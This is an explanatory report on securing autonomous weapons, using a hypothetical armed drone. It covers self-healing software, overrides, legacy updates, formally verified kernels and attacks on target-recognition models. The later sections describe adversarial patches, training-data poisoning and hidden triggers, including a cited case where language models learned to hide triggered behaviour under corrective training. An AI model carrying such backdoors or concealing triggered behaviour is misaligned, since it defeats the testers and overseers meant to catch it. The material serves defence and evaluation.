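The safest response to a suspected intrusion depends on the weapon. If a false intrusion alarm keeps a ship's defensive gun from firing for 30 seconds while a missile approaches, the crew may die. It may be safer to let the gun keep operating under close supervision, with a sailor ready to cut its power.

### Self-healing in cloud systems

Some computer systems already repair themselves after an attack. Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, tested one built by the Dutch research organisation TNO. The test used web applications in the cloud, not weapons. When the software detects a break-in followed by the execution of malicious code, it has the affected copy of the application replaced with a clean one. This erases anything the intruder left in memory or temporary files.

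The researchers ran two kinds of attack 10 times each, with two rounds of attack and repair per run. The system detected every attack step and removed the malicious code each time. Detection took an average of 3.2 seconds in one scenario and 3.8 in the other, and the restart took nine to ten seconds. The researchers also modelled a service with four copies, in which attackers kept returning and infections spread. To keep an average of at least three copies clean and running, the system had to check them every three seconds against the fastest attack, but only every 18 seconds against an attack that took ten minutes to get in.

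These are early results. The researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand, though they had designed the scenario around an AI agent, and they did not run all four copies in the experiment. They also found that after five restarts, Kubernetes, the widely used program that manages the copies, began to delay further restarts, which an attacker could exploit. Related work on an industrial controller, a type of computer much closer to those in weapons, had the same problem. Gijsen and colleagues also found that the healing mechanism needs its own access controls, because an attacker could otherwise misuse it.

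A Plover doesn't have three spare copies to take over while one restarts. At 50 metres per second, it would travel about 500 metres during a ten-second restart, which may be tolerable for the mission computer but not for the flight-control computer. The restarted software would also contain the same flaw, and Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks and recoveries could continue indefinitely unless somebody repairs it. Restarting in the wrong state could be worse, as in the earlier example where the Plover flew back to the search area.

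### Operator overrides

An operator may have information that the detectors lack, for example that an unfamiliar signal came from a newly installed radio. The operator therefore needs to be able to cancel a false alarm, and to stop the aircraft when no alarm has sounded. Gijsen and colleagues recommend that a supervisor be able to switch a self-healing system instantly to monitoring and logging only, and to restore an approved configuration. This is sensible advice, but anyone who stole the operator's credentials could use the same switch to turn off the automatic response before attacking.

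The army can reduce this danger by making some overrides harder to use than others. One operator could order the Plover to stop firing at any time, but restoring its ability to fire after an alarm might require two people with separate keys, or a technician on the ground. Each order should carry a number that the aircraft accepts only once, so that an enemy can't record a genuine order and reuse it. An order that disables a detector should also expire after a few minutes and leave an entry on the separate recorder.

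An enemy who can forge the order to stop firing can disarm the fleet, though that is usually less harmful than being able to fire its missiles. A small separate receiver that only cuts the release circuit would prevent a compromised mission computer from interfering with the stop order, but it adds another radio that may contain flaws. If the datalink is dead or jammed, no override will arrive, so the automatic response has to be good enough without one.

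### Who monitors weapons

Someone has to receive and investigate the alarms. *Air Force cyber defense taking aim at core weapon systems* (Pomerleau, 2021) described how the US Air Force was dividing this work. Mission defense teams protect important missions and installations, including computers associated with aircraft. Cyber protection teams are more specialised units that the armed services supply to US Cyber Command. Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh, then commander of the 16th Air Force, the service's main information warfare organisation, said that its defenders could work on anything from the whole network to a single weapon system. He added that many of these weapons predate the cyber threats they now face.

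The Air Force freed people for its mission defense teams by contracting out routine computer support, according to C4ISRNet's *Air Force squeezes new cyber defense teams out of its communications squadrons*. The article lists computers associated with remotely piloted systems among the things the teams defend. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tyndall Squadron Pioneers Cyber Defense* reports that one squadron's team protected the information systems that directly interact with aircraft. Teams like these could monitor the Plover's ground station and maintenance laptops. Monitoring the data bus inside an aircraft in flight is a different job, and neither article describes anyone doing it.

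AI may take over part of the work of detecting intrusions. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Task Force Lexington, which is developing AI agents for the US Army's network operations, has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents. The plan is for networks rather than weapons. Department of Defense guidance on testing new systems also allows for automation. It calls for testing whether a system can detect anomalies caused by a cyberattack, determine their cause and report them to a responsible entity, which need not be a person.

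Human crews will still have to recognise an attack and decide what to do, but they get little practice. In an earlier report, DOT&E warned that organisers of military exercises seldom let troops experience realistic cyberattacks because the disruption could spoil other training. It concluded that this gave troops and their leaders false confidence and left them unable to detect attacks quickly. A Plover crew trained in such exercises might face its first realistic intrusion during a war, when its armed aircraft are already flying.

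## Securing weapons that go years without an update

Monitoring gives an army time to repair a flaw, but some weapons get the repair years late or never. Suppose the army keeps 2,000 spare missiles for its Plovers in sealed containers, and each missile has a small guidance computer. A missile delivered in 2026 may leave its container for the first time in 2038, still running its original software.

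### Why updates stop

Some missiles are stored in sealed containers that keep out damp. A technician who opens one to update the software may have to dry, reseal and retest the missile, so the army puts off updates until it needs the weapon. A submarine on patrol may have no contact with an update server for months. Other weapons are always on duty, such as an air-defence radar that guards a capital and can't be switched off even for a few hours. Defense Daily's *DoD zeroes in on boosting cybersecurity for systems that sustain the military* describes similar obstacles in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Many of these systems are decades old and designed to run nonstop, with custom hardware and software that nobody supports any more.

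Old hardware may also be too weak for new software. A guidance computer with two megabytes of memory can't run an operating system that needs four, and a bigger chip might draw too much power. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Snyder and Heitzenrater (2024) point out that weight, heat and processing delays often limit changes to a weapon's computers, including security measures.

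Sometimes nobody can write the update. The source code may be lost, or it may belong to a supplier that has closed or refuses to share it. Engineers can still make small repairs to the machine code, but they have to retest the weapon each time. Commercial parts have a shorter life than the weapon that contains them. If a company supports its operating system for ten years, it will stop issuing fixes 15 years before the last Plover retires. Ageing signing keys can also be an obstacle.

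Meanwhile, researchers keep publishing flaws. Suppose the missile contains 50 bought components and researchers publish one flaw in each of them every five years. After ten years, 100 flaws will be public. If attackers exploit 1.4% of published flaws, as they did across all software in 2026, the chance that someone has exploited at least one of the 100 is

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

Most of those attacks would be on ordinary computers, and an enemy may have no way to get data to the faulty code in a missile. But an enemy who finds a way can use ten years of other people's research.

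### Hardware that outlives its software

*Software-Defined Defence*, an August 2026 white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues), uses the term "lifecycle paradox" for the mismatch between a weapon's long service life and its need for frequent updates. The mechanical parts of a large weapon can last for decades, while its computers, sensors and radios need replacing every few years. Its software has to change within days or weeks to keep up with new threats, and its AI models sometimes within hours. A system certified in 2025 may therefore have to run AI models trained on data from 2040.

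The mismatch is smallest for cheap drones, which may not survive long enough for their hardware to become outdated. Sofia and colleagues write that quick software changes in Ukraine can influence battles within months rather than years. A Reaper drone costs far more, flies for many years and needs testing closer to that of a crewed aircraft. For defence platforms in general, Sofia and colleagues want to cut the time from a software change to its use in the field from years to weeks. At the other extreme, a stored missile's software may never change between delivery and launch. Armed forces publish few update intervals for individual weapons. They have good reason for secrecy, because an enemy could use the intervals to estimate how long an exploit will keep working.

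In the white paper, the researchers propose a continuous cycle of design, testing and deployment, in which certifiers reassess only what a change affects. This would help a Reaper drone far more than a missile stored in a container. The researchers acknowledge that many of the methods have worked in civilian industry but have not been tested against a military enemy. Fortiss offers itself as a partner for the work, so it has a stake in the proposal.

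Leandra Bernstein reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (2026) that defence leaders were also working to secure legacy hardware as part of a wider push against cyber threats. One planned protection is zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. Randy Resnick, who directed the Pentagon's zero trust work, suggested in remarks quoted in a DefenseScoop opinion article that weapons' operational technology might not get this protection until fiscal year 2035 or later.

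### Removing code and closing routes

The simplest defence that works without patches is to have less software. Suppose the Plover's image decompressor can read 12 picture formats, but the camera produces only one. If engineers delete the code for the other 11, they also delete its flaws, including those nobody has found. They can disconnect unused ports for the same reason. They then have to retest the aircraft once, and may regret the deletion if a new camera needs one of those formats.

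A one-way link lets data out of a computer without letting any in. It can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. The Plover could use one to send its fault logs to the maintenance laptop, and an infected laptop couldn't send anything back. Because the laptop can't confirm what it has received, the aircraft has to send everything several times. If one block of data in 100 is lost at random, sending three copies leaves about one block in a million missing. Patches need a separate route because the link only carries data out of the aircraft. A one-way link is also unsuitable for the Plover's radio, because the operator could no longer call off an attack.

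If the army can't change an old program, it can put protective equipment in front of the program. A small computer between the radio and the Plover's message reader could discard overlong messages before they reached the flaw, even if the message reader's source code was lost. This guard adds weight, heat and delay, and its own software may have flaws. It also can't check the contents of a message that only the mission computer can decrypt.

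New code can avoid this type of flaw if it is written in a memory-safe language such as Rust. A C program can write past the end of a block of memory, which Rust prevents by checking the program both before and while it runs. If a message reader written in Rust lacked the same length check, it would stop with an error instead of overwriting the rules for releasing missiles. An enemy could still make the reader stop repeatedly, so it would need a safe way to recover. Memory safety also does not prevent mistakes in logic, such as the datalink timeout that let a Plover attack over a dead link.

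Rewriting an old program in a new language is expensive and can introduce new mistakes, and an old processor may have no suitable compiler. It therefore makes sense to begin with parsers, the programs that turn incoming data into a form the computer can use, such as the Plover's message reader. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) links parsers to roughly 80% of the flaws in the public CVE catalogue. DARPA was promoting its own tools for building safer parsers, but the message reader would deserve priority even if the true share were half that.

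### Varying the software across a fleet

Identical aircraft share every flaw, so an army could make them different. Snyder and Heitzenrater distinguish such diversity from redundancy. A second hydraulic line protects an aircraft against a leak, but a second identical computer does little to stop a hacker, who can attack both in the same way. They want contracts to require that every critical function have a backup that the same attack is unlikely to affect, such as one with a different type of processor.

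Suppose two companies write separate message readers for the Plover, and the army installs each on 200 aircraft. Each version independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an enemy finds and exploits.

| | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of losing all 400 aircraft** | 10% | 1% |
| **Chance of losing exactly 200** | 0% | 18% |
| **Average loss** | 40 aircraft | 40 aircraft |

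Using two versions of the software makes losing the whole fleet much less likely, but it almost doubles the chance of losing some aircraft, from 10% to 19%. That is a good trade if the main danger is that the whole fleet stops working on the first day of a war, but not if a few hijacked Plovers could do unacceptable harm. The army also has to test and patch both versions, and the two companies' programmers may make the same mistakes.

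A compiler can make the software vary across a fleet with less effort by arranging each aircraft's program differently in memory. An exploit that relies on exact addresses will then fail on most of the fleet, but one that uses a mistake in the program's logic will still work on every aircraft.

### Partitions and the seL4 kernel

Partitions limit what an intruder can do after getting in. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps each part of the software in its own area of memory and controls all communication between the parts. If an enemy takes over the Plover's image decompressor, the kernel should stop the enemy from reaching the release rules. But a flaw in the kernel could open every partition at once.

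For this reason, researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA, later called Data61, built a very small kernel called seL4 and proved it correct. Under seL4, a program can use an area of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that specifies the object and the permitted actions. The kernel stores these tokens itself, so programs can't forge them. On the Plover, the decompressor would have one capability for reading the camera's pictures and another for passing on the results, but none for the release rules.

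Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets a precise specification. The seL4 team wrote an abstract description of everything the kernel may do and proved that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

The team then proved that the specification has certain security properties. One, called integrity, is that a program can change only the data that the access policy lets it change. Another is that no program can gain more access than the policy gives it. A further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code on some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

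Proving the seL4 kernel correct took much more work than writing it. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving the tools. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof about 480,000. seL4 was only slightly slower than a similar unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message in a standard test, compared with 206.

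### The HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, tested whether such methods could protect real vehicles. Its test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The Little Bird could fly whole missions autonomously, but neither aircraft was an autonomous weapon.

DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team and gave them the source code and all the design documents. It didn't allow them physical access, because the programme concentrated on remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once. In the first six weeks, the hackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. In 2013 they gained enough access to the Little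 Bird that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, although DARPA recalls that Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune.

Over the next 16 months, researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it, including the flight controls, in Ivory, a new language that produces memory-safe C code. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message it received. The hackers then had another six weeks to break in, and failed. The quadcopter had lost a little functionality, as only about 80% of its satellite-guided route-following worked at that stage.

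In the second phase, the researchers made the test more realistic, since engineers can rarely replace all the old software in a real weapon. They added a camera program that ran on Linux, an ordinary operating system, and verified neither. The mission computer used seL4 to keep Linux in one partition and the security-critical programs, including those for communicating with the ground station, in another. This time the hackers started with administrator access to the Linux partition, so they could run any program there. After six weeks, they had neither escaped from the partition nor disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from the Linux partition while the quadcopter was in the air. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

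In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides the others if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. They also tested attacks by insiders and suppliers. Fisher and colleagues report that malicious software could not make the Little Bird leave its area, whether it was loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker or delivered inside a camera.

In February 2017 the Little Bird helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, for a test described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA, however, describes an in-flight attack with two test pilots aboard, so the accounts may concern different flights,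 or one may be wrong. In both, the attackers couldn't interfere with the flying.

### Retrofitting an old weapon

Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in formal verification, did most of the work on the Little Bird. Their method would take four steps on the Plover:

1. Run the whole of the old mission software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This doesn't improve security by itself.
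2. Split the software among several virtual machines, with as little communication between them as possible.
3. Rewrite the most critical parts, such as the message reader and the release rules, as small programs that run directly on seL4.
4. Work out which security properties the new arrangement guarantees, and which still depend on unverified code.

The camera software can then keep its flaws for years without endangering the release rules. This makes the method more useful for a rarely updated weapon than a proof about a new program. But engineers must be able to split the old software into parts, which is difficult without its source code. The processor must also support virtual machines, and the small computer in a stored missile may not.

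### What the proofs assumed and left out

The red team's failure is limited evidence of security, because the team had six weeks and an enemy has much longer. The proofs are stronger evidence, since they cover every possible input, but they hold only if their assumptions do. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A processor flaw could let an intruder cross a boundary even if seL4 enforces it correctly in software. The researchers also assumed that the encryption was sound, and they did not consider radio jamming. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, in which a program learns secrets by measuring how long operations take.

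No single proof covered a whole aircraft. The kernel's proof was the most complete, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that the argument connecting it to the vehicle's security remained informal. Even the startup proof applied to a detailed model of the startup program, not to the program itself.

Bugs found in a compiler called CompCert illustrate the danger of such gaps. Its developer had proved it correct, but a tool that tests compilers with random programs still found bugs in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. The tool found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, although it found them in the same part of every other compiler it tested.

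The biggest gap for an autonomous weapon is that a partition can't stop a hacked component from sending false data. The HACMS hackers could have sent false camera data to the rest of the aircraft, so the mission software checked that data before using it. If an enemy took over the Plover's target-recognition model, the partition would stop the enemy from moving the search boundary. But the enemy could still make the model give a civilian lorry a high score, and the release rules would accept that score as long as the lorry was inside the boundary. A proof about the release rules would still hold, because the rules would have followed their specification.

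### Adoption since HACMS

By 2017, the programme's methods had spread to more vehicles, with seL4 also running on a small US Army robot and a large military transport truck, according to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong*. Cofer's *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (2022) describes later tools that generate verified components from specifications and protect old code inside virtual machines.

Even so, few weapon programmes adopted the tools. DARPA held a demonstration day in February 2025 to change this, as Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*. Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and now ran one of DARPA's technical offices, said the defence department suffered from "learned helplessness" about software flaws and spent billions of dollars fixing them after attacks. In June DARPA announced an "accelerator" to encourage wider use,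 according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025).

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a related programme that pays for the armed services to try the tools on equipment in use and will produce a guide for others. The programme also aims to speed up authorizations to operate. ExecutiveGov reports that each project will last two years and measure security as well as the cost, time and expertise required. DARPA says the Air Force will use the methods in its Reaper programme. The Reaper is remotely operated, but it is an armed aircraft in service, so results from it would be better evidence about the Plover than the HACMS flights are.

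In 2017, Fisher and colleagues thought that full verification of all software was far out of reach and probably always would be. They recommended verifying only the parts on which the rest depends, and advised against verifying existing code because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. DARPA sometimes exaggerates, and its 2025 claim that its tools could prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all the department's systems is hard to reconcile with these limits.

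AI has since weakened the argument that formal verification costs too much. One estimate from 2006 put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000, and the proof of seL4 took 11 person-years of expert time. By 2026 AI systems could write long proofs for a computer to check. They suit this work well because the checker rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. If AI did 90% of the labour, a proof like seL4's would take about one person-year of human work. That figure is only an illustration, and public evidence of the actual saving on weapon software is lacking. Even a small patch to verified code can invalidate part of its proof, which AI could also repair.

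Engineers must still decide what to prove, even when proofs become easier to produce. If an engineer specifies the search boundary in the wrong map coordinates, AI may produce a valid proof that the Plover stays inside the wrong area. Processor flaws and hacked sensors also remain risks.

### Whether to isolate a weapon

A weapon with no radio or network connection is out of reach of a remote attacker. Other attacks are usually slower and harder to carry out against hundreds of weapons at once. However, Fisher and colleagues note that many supposedly isolated systems still connect occasionally to other computers for updates.

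Isolation also makes repairs slower. Suppose a flaw gives an enemy a 0.1% chance per day of breaking into the Plovers by radio and a 0.005% chance per day through the maintenance port. If the army can send a patch by radio and repair the flaw in 30 days, the total risk of a break-in is about 3.1%. Without the radio, only the maintenance port is exposed, but if the repair takes 900 days, the risk adds up to 4.4%. With these figures, isolation is safer only if the army can repair the flaw within about 630 days.

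An isolated weapon is hard to monitor. Snyder and Heitzenrater found that the Air Force's mission defense teams lacked suitable tools for many weapon computers, and that the tool they used most was for ordinary networks. Air Force policy also didn't generally require anyone to tell a weapon's programme office about a cyber incident. These teams get even less information from a weapon with no connection, and an intruder who got in before it went into storage could remain unnoticed for years.

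Isolation is still the right choice for a stored missile, because the missile doesn't need to communicate and few people handle it. For a Plover in regular use, the army is better off keeping a few well-protected connections for delivering patches and collecting logs.

### Updating stored weapons before issue

The army can leave the missiles sealed and update them when it takes them out for use. If an update and test take two hours and the depot has ten test stations, updating all 2,000 missiles will take 400 hours, or about 17 days of round-the-clock work. If the army needs 300 missiles in the first two days of a war, the depot can update only 240 of them in time. The army could therefore keep a few hundred missiles up to date in peacetime and leave the others until they are needed.

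Depot staff have to practise updating the missiles. Otherwise, they may discover in the first week of a war that the test stations no longer work or that the missiles reject the new signatures. Updating every missile in one place also makes the depot's computers an obvious target for an enemy, who could try to infect a test station years in advance. Another option is to store each missile in a container with an external socket, so that technicians can update it without breaking the seal. This saves time but gives an enemy another way in.

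### Limits on use and withdrawal from service

Snyder and Heitzenrater want security managed as part of engineering from early research to disposal. They model this on aircraft maintenance. The programme office would give crews approved monitoring tools and exact written procedures. It would also decide on every change to the weapon's configuration and receive reports of anything unusual. Crews would have a formal way to report mistakes in the procedures and ask for help.

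If the army can't fix a flaw, those procedures could compensate by limiting how the weapon is used. Crews might let a Plover attack only in supervised search, with an operator able to call off the attack, or fly no more than ten at once so that one exploit could affect at most 20 missiles. Commanders could also keep the aircraft away from friendly bases. Each limit makes the weapon less useful, and supervised search depends on a datalink that the enemy can jam. The limits also have to work without the flawed software. For example, limiting flight time by loading only an hour's fuel is safer than relying on a setting in the mission computer that an intruder could change.

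At some point the army may do better without the weapon. Let p be the yearly chance of a successful attack and L the loss it would cause. M is the yearly cost of the extra protection, and V is the yearly value of the weapon compared with the best alternative. The army should withdraw the weapon when

p × L + M > V

Suppose L is 100, M is 1 and V is 4, all in the same unit. If the chance of attack, p, is 1%, the left side is 2 and the army should keep the missile. If someone publishes an exploit and p rises to 5%, the left side is 6 and the army should retire it. In a war with no replacement available, V might be 20, and using the same missile would be justified. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, especially p. But writing them down forces officials to compare the weapon with an alternative instead of with a perfect weapon.

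It helps to agree in advance on events that require a decision, such as the end of a supplier's support or the loss of the last computer that can build the software. Otherwise, each year's officials can leave the problem to their successors. Snyder and Heitzenrater recommend that life-cycle plans cover security until disposal, but they don't propose a threshold for withdrawing a weapon.

Disposal needs care because other weapons may still use the same software and keys. Before the army scraps a Plover, technicians should destroy its storage chips and remove its keys from the list that ground stations trust. An enemy who bought an intact computer from a scrapyard could study it as thoroughly as one from a captured aircraft.

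## Vulnerabilities in machine-learning components

An enemy can exploit the Plover's target-recognition model without breaking into any computer. A printed pattern on the roof of a radar vehicle might hide it from the model, and a different pattern might make a civilian lorry look like a target, even though the aircraft's code is running as its programmers intended. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch, which is unrelated to a software patch.

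### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Ordinary code follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. YOLOv3, a public detector often used on aerial pictures, has more than 60 million weights (Wang, Lau and colleagues, *ARMOR*, 2026). The model combines most of them with the pixels of every picture, so no single weight represents "radar vehicle" and engineers usually can't find one that is wrong.

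Small effects can also add up. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and each of 100,000 pixels can shift it by 0.00001. A pattern that makes every pixel raise the score can move it from 0 to 1.

Engineers can't prove that the image-recognition model is correct because they have no exact rule for which pictures show a radar vehicle, like the one they can write for the software that reads messages. They can only measure how often the model fails on sample pictures, and repairing it changes those failure rates, sometimes for the worse.

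### Attacks on models and what conventional security stops

| Attack | What the enemy does | What conventional security can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulated input** | Changes what the camera sees | Almost nothing, because the picture arrives by the normal route |
| **Poisoned training data** | Adds misleading pictures or labels before training | Protect the army's own files, but not pictures that were misleading when it collected them |
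| **Hidden trigger** | Makes the model misbehave only when a certain object or pattern is in view | Show that nobody has changed the file since the manufacturer signed it, but not that it was sound then |
| **Theft or replacement of the model file** | Copies the file, or swaps it for another | Hinder theft with encryption and anti-tamper devices, and stop replacement with signature checks |

Attacks on machine-learning components can support each other. An enemy can plant a hidden trigger by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights directly. Very little poisoned data may be enough. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded with 0.005% of the training data, equivalent to five pictures in 100,000. A stolen model helps an enemy design patterns that fool the model, because the enemy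 can test thousands of them on the copy before printing one.

### Tests of printed patterns

Most public tests use public detectors and civilian cars or pedestrians, not weapons. Wang and colleagues fixed printed patterns to car roofs and tested how well a detector found the cars from a fixed camera above a side street. The detector gives each car a confidence from 0 to 1, and users normally count 0.5 or more as a detection. The researchers compared an unprotected model with two versions retrained on 780 pictures of the street, one with ordinary retraining and the other with their own method, ARMOR. During training, ARMOR blacks out backgrounds and puts random patterns on cars so that the model relies more on the cars themselves.

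| Average confidence | Unprotected | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pattern** | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| **Printed pattern** | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| **No pattern, motion blur** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| **Printed pattern, motion blur** | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR helped a great deal against the printed pattern, but it made the model much less confident about ordinary cars in blurred pictures. That could be a serious drawback on a moving aircraft.

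The attacker who made the printed pattern had the original public model but not the retrained ones. In simulations, Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to each retrained model. Average confidence then dropped to 0.14 with ordinary retraining and 0.62 with ARMOR. The strongest variant of the attack lowered the figure for ARMOR to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. The researchers stress that other defences did far worse, but an army would still have to assume that an enemy with a captured Plover could often hide a vehicle.

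Simulation can misidentify the most dangerous attack. In simulations by Woo and Lee (2026), reported in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, strips placed around a car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. The order was reversed in the paper's physical results, which its table credits to an earlier study. From about 40 metres up, the detector kept 20% to 34% of its normal confidence for cars with a roof pattern and 43% to 75% for cars with strips around them. From a drone at about 60 metres, it kept between 21% and 75% for cars with the roof pattern. That pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, so it would cover few pixels in a picture from a high-flying Plover unless the camera zoomed in.

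A much smaller pattern can work at close range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour filmed a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank but missed the person completely when it carried the printed pattern, which rules out the paper itself as the cause. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, patterns worn by volunteers were most reliable from straight ahead.

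All these tests measured whether an object could go undetected. For a weapon, mistaking a harmless object for a target is usually worse, and these results provide little evidence of how easily an enemy could cause that error outdoors.

### Finding hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger passes ordinary tests because the trigger isn't in the test pictures. The trigger can be an everyday object, such as the mug used in *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). In a preliminary experiment with a trigger of one fixed size, the attack worked up to 87% of the time at that size and noticeably less often at others. The final method is meant to work at many sizes and angles. *BadDet+* (2026) cites research showing that artificial triggers carry over poorly from digital pictures to real objects, so success rates from digital tests may overstate the danger to an aircraft.

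IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find such triggers in finished models. Its teams mainly used weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answer. In two rounds on object detectors, trigger inversion scored 0.96 and 0.93, meaning it would rate a sabotaged model as more suspicious than a clean one 96% and 93% of the time.

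An army should expect worse results on its own models, because Reese and colleagues found that detection methods often became too closely fitted to the models in a particular round. Triggers that work only some of the time can also be harder to find. In a small test on language models, methods that scored perfectly on reliable triggers gave very uneven results on unreliable ones, and at worst did little better than guessing. Clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by associating cows with grass, so investigators may be unable to tell sabotage from a poor choice of training pictures.

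### Repairs and the evidence they need

Filtering removes suspicious patterns from a picture before the model processes it, without changing the model's weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on pictures of people, using average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. Under attack, the detectors averaged 31 without a defence and 77 with NutNet, the best filter, which took about 70 milliseconds per picture. Another filter, PAD, scored 76 but took about 30 seconds per picture, in which time a Plover would fly 1.5 kilometres.

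PAD did worse in physical tests, which used 540 phone pictures taken from up to nine metres away. It tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them. On a weapon, such a filter might hide civilians standing beside a target. Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers who knew how a defence worked could often get around it. To validate a filter, testers therefore need new patterns designed to defeat it, as well as ordinary pictures to count the real objects it removes.

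Cross-checking compares the camera with another sensor. Suppose the Plover's camera wrongly accepts 2% of lorries as targets and a thermal camera wrongly accepts 5%. If the errors are independent and the aircraft attacks only when both agree, it will wrongly accept 0.1% of lorries. But if the camera misses 20% of real radar vehicles and the thermal camera misses 10%, the pair will miss 28%, and an enemy can hide a vehicle by fooling either one. The errors may not be independent, since a painted decoy with a heater inside could fool both. Testers therefore have to attack both sensors at once and count the pair's errors instead of multiplying the separate rates.

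Retraining adds correctly labelled examples of the failure to the training data and adjusts the weights again. Success on the pattern that prompted the retraining proves little, because the model may have learned to handle only that pattern. Testers should use pictures that were not used in training, along with new patterns designed against the retrained model. They should also repeat every earlier test and compare the results by type of object, weather, distance and camera movement. If they suspect a hidden trigger, passing all these tests is still only weak evidence that retraining has removed it. Reese and colleagues describe language models in which training against bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

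Engineers can also edit the weights directly, for example by deleting those that seem to respond to a trigger. TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity. If A is how often the trigger works and C is the accuracy on ordinary pictures, then

fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (C after / C before)

A repair's fidelity is the share of the trigger's success it removes multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 9% but lowers accuracy from 95% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a test on image classifiers, deleting weights scored 0.52. The triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy fell to 51% in models that had never been sabotaged. Adding a network that corrected the model's internal signals scored 0.97. However, its designers had trained that network on 288 models, half of them sabotaged, and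 the Plover's owners would have no such collection.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a hidden trigger an unsolved problem. Testers can confirm that a known trigger no longer works, but they can't try every object that might be a trigger. If the army has good evidence of sabotage, training a new model from a different starting point, on data whose origin it has checked, is safer than editing the old one.

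An army can try to prevent harm from a flaw that remains in the model by restricting the weapon's use. It might forbid attacks in fog or near towns, as long as something other than the model enforces the limits. Testers have to show that the failures occur only outside the permitted conditions, and count how many legitimate missions the restriction prevents.

Returning to an earlier model is quick, but it helps only if a later version introduced the flaw. The earlier model may have been trained on the same poisoned pictures, and it won't recognise camouflage the enemy has adopted since. Its old test report isn't enough, so testers have to run it through the current tests, including every attack discovered after the army replaced it.

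### An invented example of retraining

Suppose the enemy prints a pattern on the covers of its radar vehicles, and the Plover's model fails to detect most of the vehicles. The manufacturer retrains the model on pictures of vehicles with the pattern, then tests the original and retrained versions on 3,200 new pictures. The number of pictures is invented.

| Test pictures | Number | Errors before | Errors after |
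|---|---|---|---|
| **Radar vehicles without the pattern** | 1,000 | 40 missed | 30 missed |
| **Radar vehicles with the pattern** | 200 | 130 missed | 20 missed |
| **Lorries with plain covers** | 1,900 | 19 taken for targets | 10 taken for targets |
| **Lorries with printed covers** | 100 | 1 taken for a target | 12 taken for targets |
| **All pictures** | 3,200 | 190 (5.9%) | 72 (2.3%) |

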